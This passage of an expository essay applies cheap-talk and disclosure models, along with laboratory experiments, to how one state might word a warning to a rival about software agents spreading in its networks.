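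Type 0 becomes vaguer as the conflict grows. With the same prior and s, it sends 0 at any bias below about 0.43, 0.26 at a bias of 0.5, 0.5 at about 0.59, and 0.75 at about 0.70. As the bias approaches 0.75, the two types' wordings converge and the message conveys almost nothing. Blume and Board prove that type 0's wording rises with the bias near any stable equilibrium, meaning one that type 0 would return to after a small change in its wording. In unstable equilibria, the wording can move the other way.

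With more than two severities, the sender words every danger in the middle of the scale more gravely than the receiver would like. One of Blume and Board's examples has nine evenly spaced severities, a bias of only 0.03 and s = 0.3. The sender uses the mildest wording for the lowest three severities, the gravest for the highest four, and a separate wording for each of the two in between. Loose language can cause some of this bunching even without conflict. In an example with four severities and no bias, an error of s = 1 pushes the sender towards using only the two extremes.

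### When loose language helps, and when it does not

Loose language can let a sender and receiver communicate when exact language would not. Suppose the bias is 0.6 and the prior probability of severity 1 is still 3/4. In an exact language, type 0 can tell the truth and get a response of 0, or pose as type 1 and get a response of 1. It wants 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0, so it always poses as type 1. The receiver then learns nothing and always responds with 0.75.

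If s = 1/2, type 0 can choose a wording somewhat milder than type 1's, just over 0.5 on the scale. The receiver responds less strongly to type 0 on average, but its response rarely drops to zero because it can seldom be sure which type it faces. If type 0 copied type 1's wording, the response would average about 0.79, further from the 0.6 it wants, so it keeps to the milder wording and the receiver learns something. Averaged over both types, the sender gains exactly as much as the receiver, but all of the sender's gain goes to type 1. Type 0 would be better off with a guaranteed response of 0.75, because the response it gets in the loose language averages about 0.62 but varies a lot.

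This works when the bias is above 1/2 but below the prior probability of severity 1. If the bias is higher than that probability, type 0 wants a stronger response than the receiver would choose without any message, so it gains by looking like type 1.

The prior matters a lot for warnings, because catastrophes are rare. Blume and Board give an example with a prior of 0.1, a bias of 0.3 and s = 1. In an exact language, type 0 would tell the truth, because it wants a response of 0.3, which is closer to 0 than to 1. In the loose language, communication fails completely. Even if the receiver expected type 0 to send 0, a reading of 1 would only raise its response to about 0.15, so type 0 would gain by using graver words. Loose wording is therefore more likely to help when B already believes something grave is probable, for example because A has used a channel reserved for emergencies.

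### Words without an agreed threshold

"Anomalous", "serious" and "incident" have no agreed threshold, so a warning that uses them resembles a message in Blume and Board's model. Égré (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Vagueness*, notes that two people can set the threshold of a vague word differently without either being wrong. A 16-year-old and a 50-year-old, for example, mean different ages by "old". Words such as "intelligent" also combine several qualities, which people may weigh differently. Similarly, one agency may judge an "incident" mainly by the harm done and another by whether anybody has lost control of a system, so they could disagree about the word even if they agreed on all the facts.

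Translation adds error. The Chinese word *shijian*, for instance, can be translated as "incident" or the more neutral "event". But misunderstandings also arise within one language. Blume and Board (2009), in *Language Barriers*, quote a complaint from a white paper on American electricity transmission that "the same words have opposite meanings to different people" in discussions of who should pay for new lines.

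The model suggests that if A wants a stronger response than B would choose, A would describe a mild fault as "anomalous activity" rather than a "minor malfunction". B might take the vaguer phrase for something worse, and could not tell how much of the vagueness was deliberate.

The main weakness of the analogy is that both sides in the model know the size of the error, s, as well as the bias and the prior, and each side's best choice depends on all three. Two governments that have exchanged few warnings can only guess how far apart their readings are. In the worked case, a receiver who thought the error was half its true size would respond to a reading of 0.26 with 0.04 instead of the 0.5 that the sender may have counted on.

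Errors in the model are also as likely to make a message seem less serious as more serious, whereas a translator might always choose the stronger word. The receiver in the model must act on one message, while B may be able to call and ask what "anomalous" means.

Blume (2018), in *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games*, considers a sender and a receiver with identical interests who both know that there are enough words to describe every case. They may still fail to communicate fully, because each can be unsure what the other knows about the available words. A vocabulary much larger than they need can solve this problem.

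### One word, different meanings

B may also not know which words A could have used. In an example from Blume and Board's *Language Barriers*, sender and receiver want the same response, but the sender may have two words or only one. Suppose every duty officer in A's government can send a bare alert, but only half are authorized to declare an emergency, and B cannot tell which kind is writing. An officer limited to the alert sends it at every severity, so B's best response to that officer would be 0.5.

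An officer who can either send an alert or declare an emergency sends the alert when severity is below 0.62 and declares an emergency when it is above. B would respond to this officer's alert at 0.31 if it knew the officer could also declare an emergency. Because B does not know, it responds at 0.43, which is wrong both for this officer and for one who can only send alerts. The alert is ambiguous even though nobody has chosen a word loosely or tried to mislead. A could remove the ambiguity by telling B in advance which officers may declare an emergency.

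A common reporting standard could settle what loose words mean. *Private Languages* (2026) models senders who use words differently and finds that small private differences can greatly change how informative their reports are. In that model, a reporting standard helps as much by giving senders a common language as by deterring falsehoods.

However, it is not always better for the receiver to know exactly what each sender means. Chiba (2019), in *Vagueness of Language*, studied senders who use the same word for different things because they expect different dangers. In a version of Chiba's example adapted to the severity scale, one of two offices in A's government is writing to B. One office watches systems whose severity is either 0 or 0.6, and the other watches systems whose severity is either 0 or 1. All four cases are equally likely. Each office writes "serious" for the worse of its two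 cases. B does not know which office is writing, so it responds to "serious" at 0.8, the average of 0.6 and 1.

Suppose the bias is 0.35. If B knew that the office with the milder dangers was writing, it would respond to "serious" at 0.6. That office would then write "serious" even when nothing was wrong, because it wants a response of 0.35, which is closer to 0.6 than to 0. B would therefore have to ignore the warning. When B doesn't know which office is writing, a false "serious" brings a response of 0.8, which is further from 0.35 than 0 is, so the office tells the truth.

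| Bias | B's expected squared error if it knows which office is writing | B's expected squared error if it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.045 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.18 |

B gains from not knowing which office is writing only when the bias is between 0.3 and 0.4. Below that range, both offices would be honest anyway, and B would respond better if it knew. Above it, the office with the milder dangers would exaggerate even if exaggerating brought a response of 0.8, and B could no longer believe either office.

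## Secrets, other audiences and the wish not to lie

Bias explains why B may not believe a precise number from A, but not why A would hold back a file signature or a network address, which B can check for itself. Even if A wanted exactly the response that is best for B, it might hold these details back because they could expose its spies or give B a weapon. Other people might read the warning, or A might want to be able to disown it later. A government that has something to hide but dislikes lying may also say little instead of inventing a cover story.

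### Detail that gives away a source

Suppose A secretly planted software in B's networks and used it to find the agents. B learns nothing about the software from a bare alert. If A names the repository where the agents are working, B may wonder how A could see them there. If A also sends its traffic logs, B has a good chance of working out which machine recorded them. If B does, A would lose its access, which it values at 20 on the same scale as the benefits of B's response.

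| Warning | Benefit to A | Chance that B finds the source | Expected loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare alert | 2 | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| Alert that names the repository | 6 | 5% | 1 | 5 |
| Alert with the repository and the logs | 8 | 25% | 5 | 3 |

A does best to name the repository but withhold the logs, because most of the benefit comes from B knowing where to look and most of the risk comes from the logs. A would send everything if it valued its access at less than 10, and only the bare alert if it valued its access at more than 80. If the danger were grave enough to more than double all three benefits, A would do best to send the logs and accept the risk.

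Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Secrets in Global Governance*, call this kind of choice a disclosure dilemma. They study states that have evidence of another state breaking an international rule. Such a state may gain from publishing the evidence, but it loses if others change their behavior in response. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Serbian leaders went back to remove the evidence. The United States won wide support in 1962 by publishing its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, but five months later an internal assessment concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection.

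The dilemma disappears if the other side already knows how the sender collects its information, is about to find out, or cannot do anything about it. A could send its logs freely if B had already found the planted software.

A state could also remove the sensitive parts and publish only its conclusions, which intelligence agencies call scrubbing. Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. Others often need the missing details to act, and a claim without them is hard to believe when the sender has a stake in the outcome. In the example, if B's doubts cut the benefit of naming the repository from 6 to 3, the net benefit would fall to 2, and A would do better to send the logs too.

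However, these arguments mostly concern accusations, which have to convince other governments or a court. A warning has to convince only B, and B can search the named repository itself. Scrubbing therefore weakens a warning less than it weakens an accusation, as long as it leaves B something to check.

Carnegie and Carson think an international organisation can ease the dilemma by receiving the evidence in confidence, checking it, and publishing only its own conclusions. In their data, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling confidential information. In the 1990s, the United States at first withheld intelligence from the tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia. After the tribunal adopted better protections, American officials shared evidence that helped it indict leaders including Slobodan Milošević.

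Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the idea on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They combined new data on the intelligence states gave the agency with an analysis of every case of nuclear proliferation. When the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The timing makes the cause harder to isolate. According to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the agency began to rely more on outside information after inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a huge nuclear weapons program. That discovery also gave governments a new reason to share what they knew.

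Confidential channels can leak. The same analysis, prompted by a graph that had reached the Associated Press, warned that careless handling of outside information could seriously compromise the agency's credibility. But an imperfect channel can still be useful. One official told Carnegie and Carson that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. Most other states still could not get into them.

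A third party could look at A's logs and tell B only that the danger was real. Both governments would have to trust it, and it would have to work fast enough for the warning to be useful. A could also abuse the arrangement by sharing only evidence that suited it, a risk that Carnegie and Carson acknowledge.

### Detail that works as a weapon

Suppose the agents are getting into machines through a flaw in widely used software, and only A has identified it. B needs to know what the flaw is to fix it on its own machines. But B could also use it to break into A's machines, and so could anyone who intercepted the warning.

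Unlike the risk to a source, this risk shrinks once A has repaired its own systems. If the expected loss from describing the flaw is 5 today and 1 after the repairs, the full warning has a net benefit of 3 today and 7 later, compared with 5 for a warning that names only the repository. So A would name the repository today and describe the flaw later, if the delay did not reduce the benefit to B too much. A vague first warning may therefore mean that more detail is coming. The delay is dangerous if the agents spread faster than A can make repairs.

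Some details help B find a danger without giving it the means to cause one. For example, B cannot reconstruct a program from its file signature, though it may still find a copy by searching for the signature, so a small risk remains. A description of how the agents get in is harder to make safe, because B needs the same facts to block the attack as to repeat it.

### When someone else is listening

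Warnings often reach people other than the receiver. A's investors may hear about a warning to B and sell their shares, or A's allies may ask why they weren't told first. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second listener can make a sender either more or less honest.

Their model has two possible states of the world and two listeners, each of whom chooses between two actions. Suppose the danger is either mild or grave, and the listeners are B and a group of investors. B wants to take strong measures, and the investors want to sell, only if the danger is grave. For each listener and each state, one number gives A's gain when the listener takes the action that suits the true state instead of the other action. A negative number means that A would rather mislead that listener in that state.

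In private, A can be honest with a listener only if both of that listener's numbers are positive. In public, A has to send everyone the same message, so the two listeners' numbers are added together, and A can be honest if neither total is negative.

| A's gain if B acts on the truth (grave, mild) | A's gain if investors do (grave, mild) | Totals (grave, mild) | Honest with B in private? | Honest in public? |
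|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | −4, 2 | −1, 3 | Yes | No |
| 2, −1 | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | No | Yes |
| 2, −1 | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | No | Yes |

In the first row, A wants B to know the truth but fears that investors will sell if they learn of a grave danger. In public, A would call even a grave danger mild, so nobody could believe what it said. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They suggest that it might reduce summit talks to "vacuous posturing" if every statement were public.

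In the other two rows, A wants B alarmed even when the danger is mild, so B cannot believe a private warning. B can believe a public one because a false alarm would also frighten investors. In the last row, A could not be honest with investors in private either, because it always wants them calm. In public, its wish to alarm B and its wish to calm investors offset each other, so A is honest. Farrell and Gibbons expect the same of a company that wants bond raters to think it is doing well and its union to think it is doing badly.

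If a sender in this model would be honest with each listener separately, it would also be honest with both together. That doesn't always hold with three types of sender. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found cases in which the sender can convey information in private but no public message is credible.

A second listener can also make a message coarse without making it worthless. Suppose that A and B have no conflict at all, so that with a private message A would report the exact severity. If the warning is public, investors react in proportion to the severity they infer from it, and this costs A 0.2 times that severity. When the true severity is t and both listeners infer r, A's total loss is

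(r − t)² + 0.2r,

which is smallest at r = t − 0.1. A therefore behaves in public like a sender with a bias of −0.1, even though it agrees with B about everything. As in the earlier example with that bias, the most it can credibly announce is whether the severity is below or above 0.7. If the reaction of investors cost A 0.5 times the severity or more, a public warning would convey nothing about how grave the danger was.

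Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, ran the first laboratory test of the two-listener model, with 48 students at Princeton. They compared each two-listener game with the two one-listener games it was built from, making ten comparisons in all. Senders became more honest, less honest or stayed the same as the model predicts in all ten, and receivers adjusted their trust as predicted in eight. Receivers seemed to focus on their own relationship with the sender and partly ignored the other listener, although they improved with practice. A government that receives a public warning could easily make the same mistake, especially if it doesn't know whom else the sender had in mind, and it would have much less practice.

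Sometimes a sender prefers to leave both listeners guessing. In an example from Farrell and Gibbons, a government plans to build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods. If it doesn't announce which one, residents of both may go on investing in their homes. Similarly, A might tell both B and a third state, C, that the agents are in one of their networks without saying which. Both would then search, whereas C would stop if A named B. This works only if each state thinks a 50% chance of having the agents justifies a search. C would find nothing, so it would have good reason to distrust A's next warning.

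The other listener may also be a state that would copy the misconduct. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, asked why the United States sometimes hid what it knew about other countries' secret nuclear programs, although it wanted to stop them. They suggest that publicity can encourage further violations, because other states may conclude that breaking the rules is more common and less shameful than they had thought, or may feel threatened by the new program and start their own. In their model, the informed state stays quiet only if it cannot make the violator stop and others are likely to follow.

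An early presentation of the work by Carnegie and Carson (2014) covered 13 nuclear programs that American intelligence had detected before the country concerned openly demonstrated a capability. Declassified documents showed that American leaders often reasoned along these lines. But frequent concealment could also undermine confidence that anyone was enforcing the rules. The parallel with warnings is loose because the United States was hiding another state's deliberate violation, whereas A wants B to know about the agents. But A might have similar worries about a public warning if criminals could learn from it that such agents can spread undetected.

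### Warnings that the sender can disown

People who propose illegal deals often hint at them, because a hint is harder to prove. *What happens in vagueness* (2025) reports two experiments on this. One player, the schemer, could cooperate with an accomplice to take money from a third player, the mark. When another player, the cop, was watching, schemers were more likely to send the accomplice the message "Some things are better left unsaid". The accomplice usually understood and joined in. In the second experiment, schemers wrote their own messages. These were vaguer when the cop was watching, and again the accomplice usually cooperated.

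The hint works because the accomplice only has to guess what the schemer wants, while the cop needs proof. A state might want the same protection when it warns a rival. A's legislature might object to helping B, or admitting that the agents escaped from one of A's laboratories might lead to claims for compensation. If A sends only "anomalous activity detected", it can later deny that it knew where the agents came from.

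But the accomplice in these experiments already knew the game and only had to decide whether to join in. B may not know that there are any agents, and it cannot guess from a hint which repository they are in. Deniable wording is more useful when both sides already know the main facts. If B had been watching the same agents for a week, even a short remark from A's ambassador could show B that A had seen them too and was worried.

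Deniability also conflicts with other things A wants. B has less reason to act on a warning that A might later disown, and if a disaster follows, A will want to prove that it warned B clearly. A bare alert gives A some protection either way, because A can point to it if the danger turns out to be serious and say it never claimed much if nothing happens. This protects A's officials more than it helps either country.

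Schemers wrote more plainly when no cop was watching, so a private channel reduces the need for hints, but only as far as A trusts B not to publish the message. If A expects B to read the warning aloud at a press conference, A has to word the private message as carefully as a public one.

### Vagueness as an alternative to lying

Suppose B replies to A's alert by asking how A found the agents. A could invent a story, such as a report from a software company, or it could say that the information came from "several sources", which is true but doesn't identify them. Serra-Garcia and colleagues studied how people choose between a false statement and a vague one.

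In their experiment, 96 students at Tilburg University played 21 rounds in pairs, with a new partner each round. Both players could contribute to a joint project, which was equally likely to have a low (0), middle (0.75) or high (1.5) value. One player, the leader, saw the value and moved first. The follower saw only whether the leader had contributed and any message the leader had sent. The table gives a player's points in each case.

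| Value of the project | Neither contributes | Only this player contributes | Only the partner contributes | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Middle | 40 | 30 | 100 | 90 |
| High | 40 | 60 | 160 | 180 |

Contributing raises a player's own points only if the expected value is above 1. With no information the follower expects 0.75, so it should not contribute. If it knows only that the value is middle or high, it expects 1.125 and should contribute.

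At the middle value, both players do better if both contribute than if neither does, but a follower who knew the value would keep its money and take 100 points instead of 90. The leader therefore wants the follower to believe that the value could be high. A state would be in the same position if it knew that a danger was moderate and feared that its rival would leave the work to others if it found out.

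Each group of 32 students played under one of three sets of rules. Leaders in the first group could send no message. Those in the second had to name exactly one value, though it could be false. Those in the third could name any combination of values or send a blank message. When the value was middle, leaders sent these messages:

| Message when the value was middle | One value required | Vague messages allowed |
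|---|---|---|
| "Middle" (true) | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| "High" (false) | 63.3% | 27.5% |
| "Low" (false) | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Several values, or blank | not available | 40.0% |

When leaders had to be precise, they contributed and claimed that the value was high in 43.3% of cases. When they could be vague, this fell to 18.3%. The share who told the exact truth did not change, so vague messages replaced lies rather than honest reports.

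Vague messages can hide a middle value only if leaders also send them when the value is high. But leaders with a high value said so precisely in 77.6% of cases, so when a leader had contributed and sent a blank message, there was a 63% chance that the value was middle and a 37% chance that it was high.

Followers hardly reacted to this. When the leader had contributed, followers contributed 87% of the time after "high", 79% after a blank message and 71% after "middle or high". Serra-Garcia and colleagues conclude that followers did not realise that vague messages were hiding bad news. After a blank message, however, contributing was not a mistake, since the expected value was still just above 1. It was a mistake after "middle or high", although leaders sent that message so rarely that its average meaning is uncertain. Players earned about 86% to 87% of the possible points under all three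 sets of rules, so lies and vagueness made little difference to earnings.

Followers in the experiment could see that the leader had put in its own money, and they mostly copied the leader. B may not be able to see whether A is taking its own precautions, so a vague warning could be less persuasive than the experiment's blank messages. The evidence for differences between the rules is also limited, because the experiment tested each set of rules on only four separate groups of eight students.

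People can care as much about seeming honest as about being honest. Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, asked people online to report a random number from 1 to 10 that only they could see, and paid them more for higher reports. In some tasks people could report several numbers, and the experimenters picked one at random to set the payment. Someone who had seen a 3 could report "3 or 10", which was true and raised the average payment from 3 to 6.5.

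When participants were anonymous to the experimenters, they lied less if they could be vague, but reported higher numbers on average. Most vague reports combined the true number with 10. Identifiable participants were vague more often but chose less obvious combinations, perhaps because "3 or 10" looks like a trick. Governments that deal with each other for decades are always identifiable, so their vague statements may be harder to see through than anonymous ones.

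Senders who face a cost for lying may exaggerate rather than speak vaguely. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by adding a cost of lying that rises with the size of the lie. This cost could come from a guilty conscience, the effort of faking evidence, or penalties if someone checks later. In equilibrium, almost every sender still exaggerates. The receiver expects this and adjusts for it, so the literal truth would make the danger seem milder than it is.

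With the squared losses of the earlier examples, suppose that the bias is 0.1 and that A's penalty for lying is the square of the exaggeration. Over most of the scale, A then adds about 0.1 to the true severity. It reports a danger of 0.4 as 0.5, and B correctly infers 0.4. A does not exaggerate further, as it would if lying carried no penalty, because the added penalty would exceed the gain. Reports cannot go above 1, so A reports every danger above about 0.86 as 1, and B cannot tell these dangers apart. B's expected squared error is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 when lying carries no penalty.

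Kartik's main results still hold if the sender can make vague statements or stay silent without penalty. The receivers in his model allow for the sender's motives when they read a vague statement, while many followers at Tilburg took one at face value. A government's choice between a vague warning and an inflated one may therefore depend on how suspicious it expects its rival to be. It also depends on whether the rival can check the claim later, since a government risks little by lying if nobody can catch it.

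## How a receiver reads a warning without detail

When B reads "anomalous activity detected", it can ask why A sent nothing more. If A wanted B to stay calm and had evidence that the danger was mild, it would probably have attached that evidence. Economists have extended this reasoning to conclude that B should assume the worst. But the reasoning rests on assumptions that often fail between rival states, and experiments show that many readers don't reason that far.

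### Why missing detail can signal the worst

In a simple model, an agreement obliges A to send B at least a bare alert about a danger, and A wants B's response to be as weak as possible. A knows the danger's severity, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and can attach evidence that proves it. B matches its response to the severity it expects.

If A never attached evidence, B would respond to a bare alert at 0.5, the average severity. A would then do better by proving any severity below 0.5. Once it did, bare alerts would come only from dangers between 0.5 and 1, and B would respond to them at 0.75. A would then prove everything below 0.75, which would raise B's response to 0.875, and so on up to 1. Economists call this unravelling. In equilibrium, A proves the severity every time, and B would take missing evidence to mean the worst possible danger.

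Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of the argument about sellers in 1981. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the steps with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 report their grades, the others average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 gains by reporting. The rest then average 2.45, and the process continues.

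A might also be able to prove only an upper limit, such as "severity at most 0.6". By the same reasoning, B can infer that A would have proved a smaller limit if it could, and read the message as a severity of 0.6.

The argument still works if A wants only a slightly weaker response than B does. With a bias of −0.1 and a response of 0.5 to bare alerts, A prefers a bare alert only for severities between 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, A gets a weaker response by disclosing the severity, and above 0.7, a response of 0.5 is too weak even for A. The severities that A hides average 0.6, so B raises its response to 0.6. The hidden range then moves up, and B's response rises with it to 1. With cheap talk and the same bias, B could learn only whether the severity was above or below 0.7.

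### Where the argument breaks down between rivals

If B cannot verify A's claims, it can conclude little from the fact that A left a number out. B has grounds for suspicion only when A leaves out details it could have backed up, such as a file signature or traffic logs.

It also tends to be easier to prove that a danger is at least as serious as claimed than to prove that it is no worse. A can show that the agents are on a particular server, but it can hardly show that they are nowhere else. A state that wants to calm its rival may therefore have no evidence to attach to its warning even when the danger is mild, and B would be wrong to treat the lack of evidence as concealment.

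The argument is stronger when A wants B alarmed, but it then supports the opposite conclusion. A would send proof of a grave danger if it had any, so a warning without detail suggests that the danger is mild or the evidence weak.

Sending the evidence must also cost A nothing, which is not the case if it exposes a source or describes a flaw that B could exploit. Smith sets out a model, which goes back to Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983), in which disclosure has a fixed cost. Applied to A and B, with the cost c measured in units of B's response, A proves the severity only below a cut-off T. B reads a bare alert as the midpoint between T and 1. At the cut-off, A is indifferent between paying the cost and accepting B's response to a bare alert:

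T + c = (1 + T)/2, which gives T = 1 − 2c.

If c is 0.1, A proves severities below 0.8, and B takes an alert without evidence to mean a severity of 0.9. If c is 0.5 or more, A never attaches evidence, and B takes an alert to mean 0.5, the average severity of all dangers. So a receiver should infer less from missing evidence when it knows the sender would lose a lot by sharing it. But B usually cannot know c, since A would have to reveal how vulnerable its source was.

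To infer severity from missing evidence, B also has to know whether A wants it calm or alarmed. If A wants B either as calm or as alarmed as possible, and B thinks the two equally likely, B responds to a warning without evidence at 0.5. A state that wants B calm then proves severities below 0.5 and hides the rest, and a state that wants B alarmed does the opposite. Half of all warnings arrive without evidence, and because the hidden severities average 0.5, B learns nothing about severity from its absence.

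### Senders who may know no more

Unravelling also requires B to be sure that A has the evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One of his answers was that investors cannot be sure the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea and found that managers disclose only some of what they know.

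For a warning, let q be the probability that A knows only that something is wrong. Otherwise A knows the severity and can freely prove it. A again wants the weakest response, and B responds to a bare alert with some level r. If A knows the severity, A proves it when the severity is below r and sends a bare alert when it is above r.

B therefore receives bare alerts from two kinds of sender. Ignorant senders account for a probability of q, and the severity in their cases averages ½. Senders who are hiding something account for (1 − q)(1 − r), and the severity in their cases averages (1 + r)/2. B's best response is the weighted average:

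r = [q/2 + (1 − q)(1 − r)(1 + r)/2] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − r)].

Multiplying out and collecting terms leaves (1 − r)² = qr². So 1 − r = r√q, and

r = 1/(1 + √q).

If q is 1/4, A proves the severity when it is below 0.67, and B estimates the severity at 0.67 when it receives an alert without detail. A reader who inferred nothing from the missing detail would estimate it at 0.5.

| Chance that A knows no more (q) | B's response to a bare alert | Share of bare alerts from senders who know no more |
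|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | none |
| 1% | 0.91 | 10% |
| 4% | 0.83 | 20% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 71% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 100% |

The share in the last column is √q, which is also the proportion of all warnings that are bare alerts. Even if A almost always knows the severity, a small chance that it doesn't lets it hide the gravest cases by sending bare alerts. When q is 1%, one warning in ten is a bare alert, and in nine out of ten of these A knows the severity but withholds it.

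B should not assume a worse danger than the formula implies, because no pattern of withholding by A would justify it. This follows from a result on companies by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), which Smith notes. For example, with q at 1/4, the average severity behind a bare alert would be only 0.65 if A hid every severity above 0.5, and also 0.65 if A hid only those above 0.8.

When A wants a response only a little weaker than B's, B has even less reason for alarm. With a bias of −0.1 and q at 1/4, B's best response to a bare alert is 0.56. A hides only severities between 0.56 and 0.76, and would rather B knew about any graver danger. At q = 1/4, the formula 1/(1 + √q) applies only if A's bias is about −0.17 or more negative.

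If A wants B alarmed, it shares its evidence when the danger is grave and withholds it when the danger is mild. On a scale from 0 to 1, B therefore estimates the severity behind a warning without detail at 1 − 1/(1 + √q), where q is the chance that A has no details to share. The estimate is 0.33 when q is 1/4. The same warning could imply a severity of 0.67 if it came from a state that was equally likely to be ignorant but wanted B to stay calm.

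### Mistaking ignorance for concealment

An ignorant A cannot avoid the suspicion, because it cannot prove that it knows nothing more. In the example with q at 1/4, the average severity when an ignorant A sends an alert is 0.5, but B responds at 0.67. B is right to do so, because it cannot tell this alert from one sent by an A that is withholding information.

B can also overestimate how much A knows. An intelligence agency that assumes its rival knows everything will treat every gap in a warning as deliberate. The table shows how much B loses from this mistake if the true value of q is 1/4 and A knows how B will respond.

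| B's response to a bare alert | Severities that A hides | B's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Above 0.50 | 0.052 |
| 0.67 | Above 0.67 | 0.037 |
| 0.83 | Above 0.83 | 0.050 |
| 1.00 | None | 0.083 |

If B thought A was ignorant only 4% of the time, it would choose 0.83, which would be almost as bad for B as inferring nothing at all. If B assumes the worst, A has to prove everything it knows, but B also responds at full strength to every honest alert from an A that knows no more. B's expected error is then as large as if it had never received a warning.

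The right value of q falls with time. In the first hours A's analysts may well know nothing beyond the alert, but this is harder to believe two weeks later. If q falls from 50% to 4% in that time, B's best reading of the same bare alert rises from 0.59 to 0.83, although A has sent nothing new. A state that still knows nothing more after two weeks will therefore look worse than it deserves, particularly if B thinks highly of that state's analysts.

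B may sometimes be able to find out whether A knew more, for example from its own spies. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* studies investors who may learn whether a company has received information, and finds that the company withholds less as this becomes more likely. If q were 1/4 and B had an even chance of finding out, A would hide only severities above 0.77 instead of 0.67. An ignorant A would also gain, because B would respond at 0.5 when it discovered that A was ignorant and at 0.66 when it did not, for an average of 0.58. A state that is often ignorant therefore has some reason to let its rival see what its sensors can detect, unless that would help the rival evade them.

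A's later behavior can also reveal that it was hiding something. Jung and Kwon describe managers who stay quiet until investors learn of bad news from another source, and then release information showing that things are not as bad as investors fear. If B found the agents itself and began shutting down networks, and A immediately produced logs showing that the agents were on only a few machines, B could infer that A probably had the logs when it sent the bare alert. B would need to check the logs' dates, though, because A might have collected them after the alert.

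Finally, a sender may know the severity but be unable to show it. Smith points out that the same model covers a manager who has information but cannot credibly convey it, and one who does not care about the share price. Similarly, A might have an unbreakable rule against releasing anything from a particular source. If the rule applies at every severity, B can include such cases in q. B then learns no more about the danger from the omission than if A were ignorant, even though A is hiding a great deal.

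### How people read missing numbers

In laboratory experiments, receivers are usually too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game with 324 people, mostly undergraduates. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed it. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. Everyone knew that the sender always had the number, so receivers should have taken silence to mean 1.

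The experiment's numbers can be reversed to match a warning, so that 5 is the gravest danger and the sender wants the receiver to guess low. In the version with fixed roles and no feedback, senders revealed dangers of 1 and 2 about 95% of the time, 3 in 82% of cases, 4 in 42% and 5 in only 11%. When senders said nothing, the danger averaged 4.27, but receivers guessed 3.76 on average because they underestimated how often senders revealed a danger of 4.

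Receivers kept making this mistake when Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten, and lost about the same share of what they could have earned as before. Showing players how often senders had revealed each number didn't help. Neither did having them take turns as senders, although many who guessed naively as receivers were shrewd about withholding numbers as senders.

Receivers improved when they learned the true number after every round. Over the last 15 of the 45 rounds, their guesses after silence averaged 4.51, close to the actual average severity of 4.54. Governments, which exchange few warnings, rarely get this kind of practice.

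### Vague limits and exact numbers

*Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021) tested what happens when senders can also be vague. Its 158 participants in Munich each played 15 rounds, in which only the sender could see a number from 0 to 5. One group of senders could disclose any range containing the true number, while the other had to disclose the exact number or nothing. Senders again wanted a high guess, so the scale is reversed here, with 5 as the gravest danger.

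Theory predicts that a sender who can use ranges will give the true severity as the upper limit and include everything below it. At severity 3, it says "at most 3". A naive reader takes the midpoint of that range and guesses 1.5. A sceptical reader guesses 3, reasoning that a sender with a milder case would have named a lower limit. A naive reader who hears nothing guesses 2.5, the average of the whole scale.

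Senders mostly behaved as predicted. The main exception was at severity 4, where they stayed silent more often than they said "at most 4". Receivers' guesses clustered at the sceptical and the naive answers. Deversi and colleagues classed receivers as naive if they gave the naive answer in at least 15% of the rounds without an exact number, and as sceptical otherwise. By this rule, 57% were sceptical.

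Forcing senders to be exact made their messages clearer but less frequent. Senders disclosed something in 75% of rounds when they could give ranges, but in only 51.5% when they had to give exact numbers. Under the exact rule, they almost never disclosed severities of 4 and 5, and disclosed a severity of 3 only 40% of the time. After silence, receivers guessed a severity of about 3.35, when the true average was 3.75.

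The last column of the next table shows how much receivers' average error changed when senders had to be exact. It covers only rounds in which senders followed the strategy that theory predicts.

| Severity | Predicted message with ranges | Naive guess | Sceptical guess | Change in error with exact numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "0" | 0 | 0 | +0.03 |
| 1 | "At most 1" | 0.5 | 1 | −0.12 |
| 2 | "At most 2" | 1 | 2 | −0.37 |
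| 3 | "At most 3" | 1.5 | 3 | −0.53 |
| 4 | "At most 4" | 2 | 4 | −0.46 |
| 5 | Nothing | 2.5 | 5 | +0.19 |

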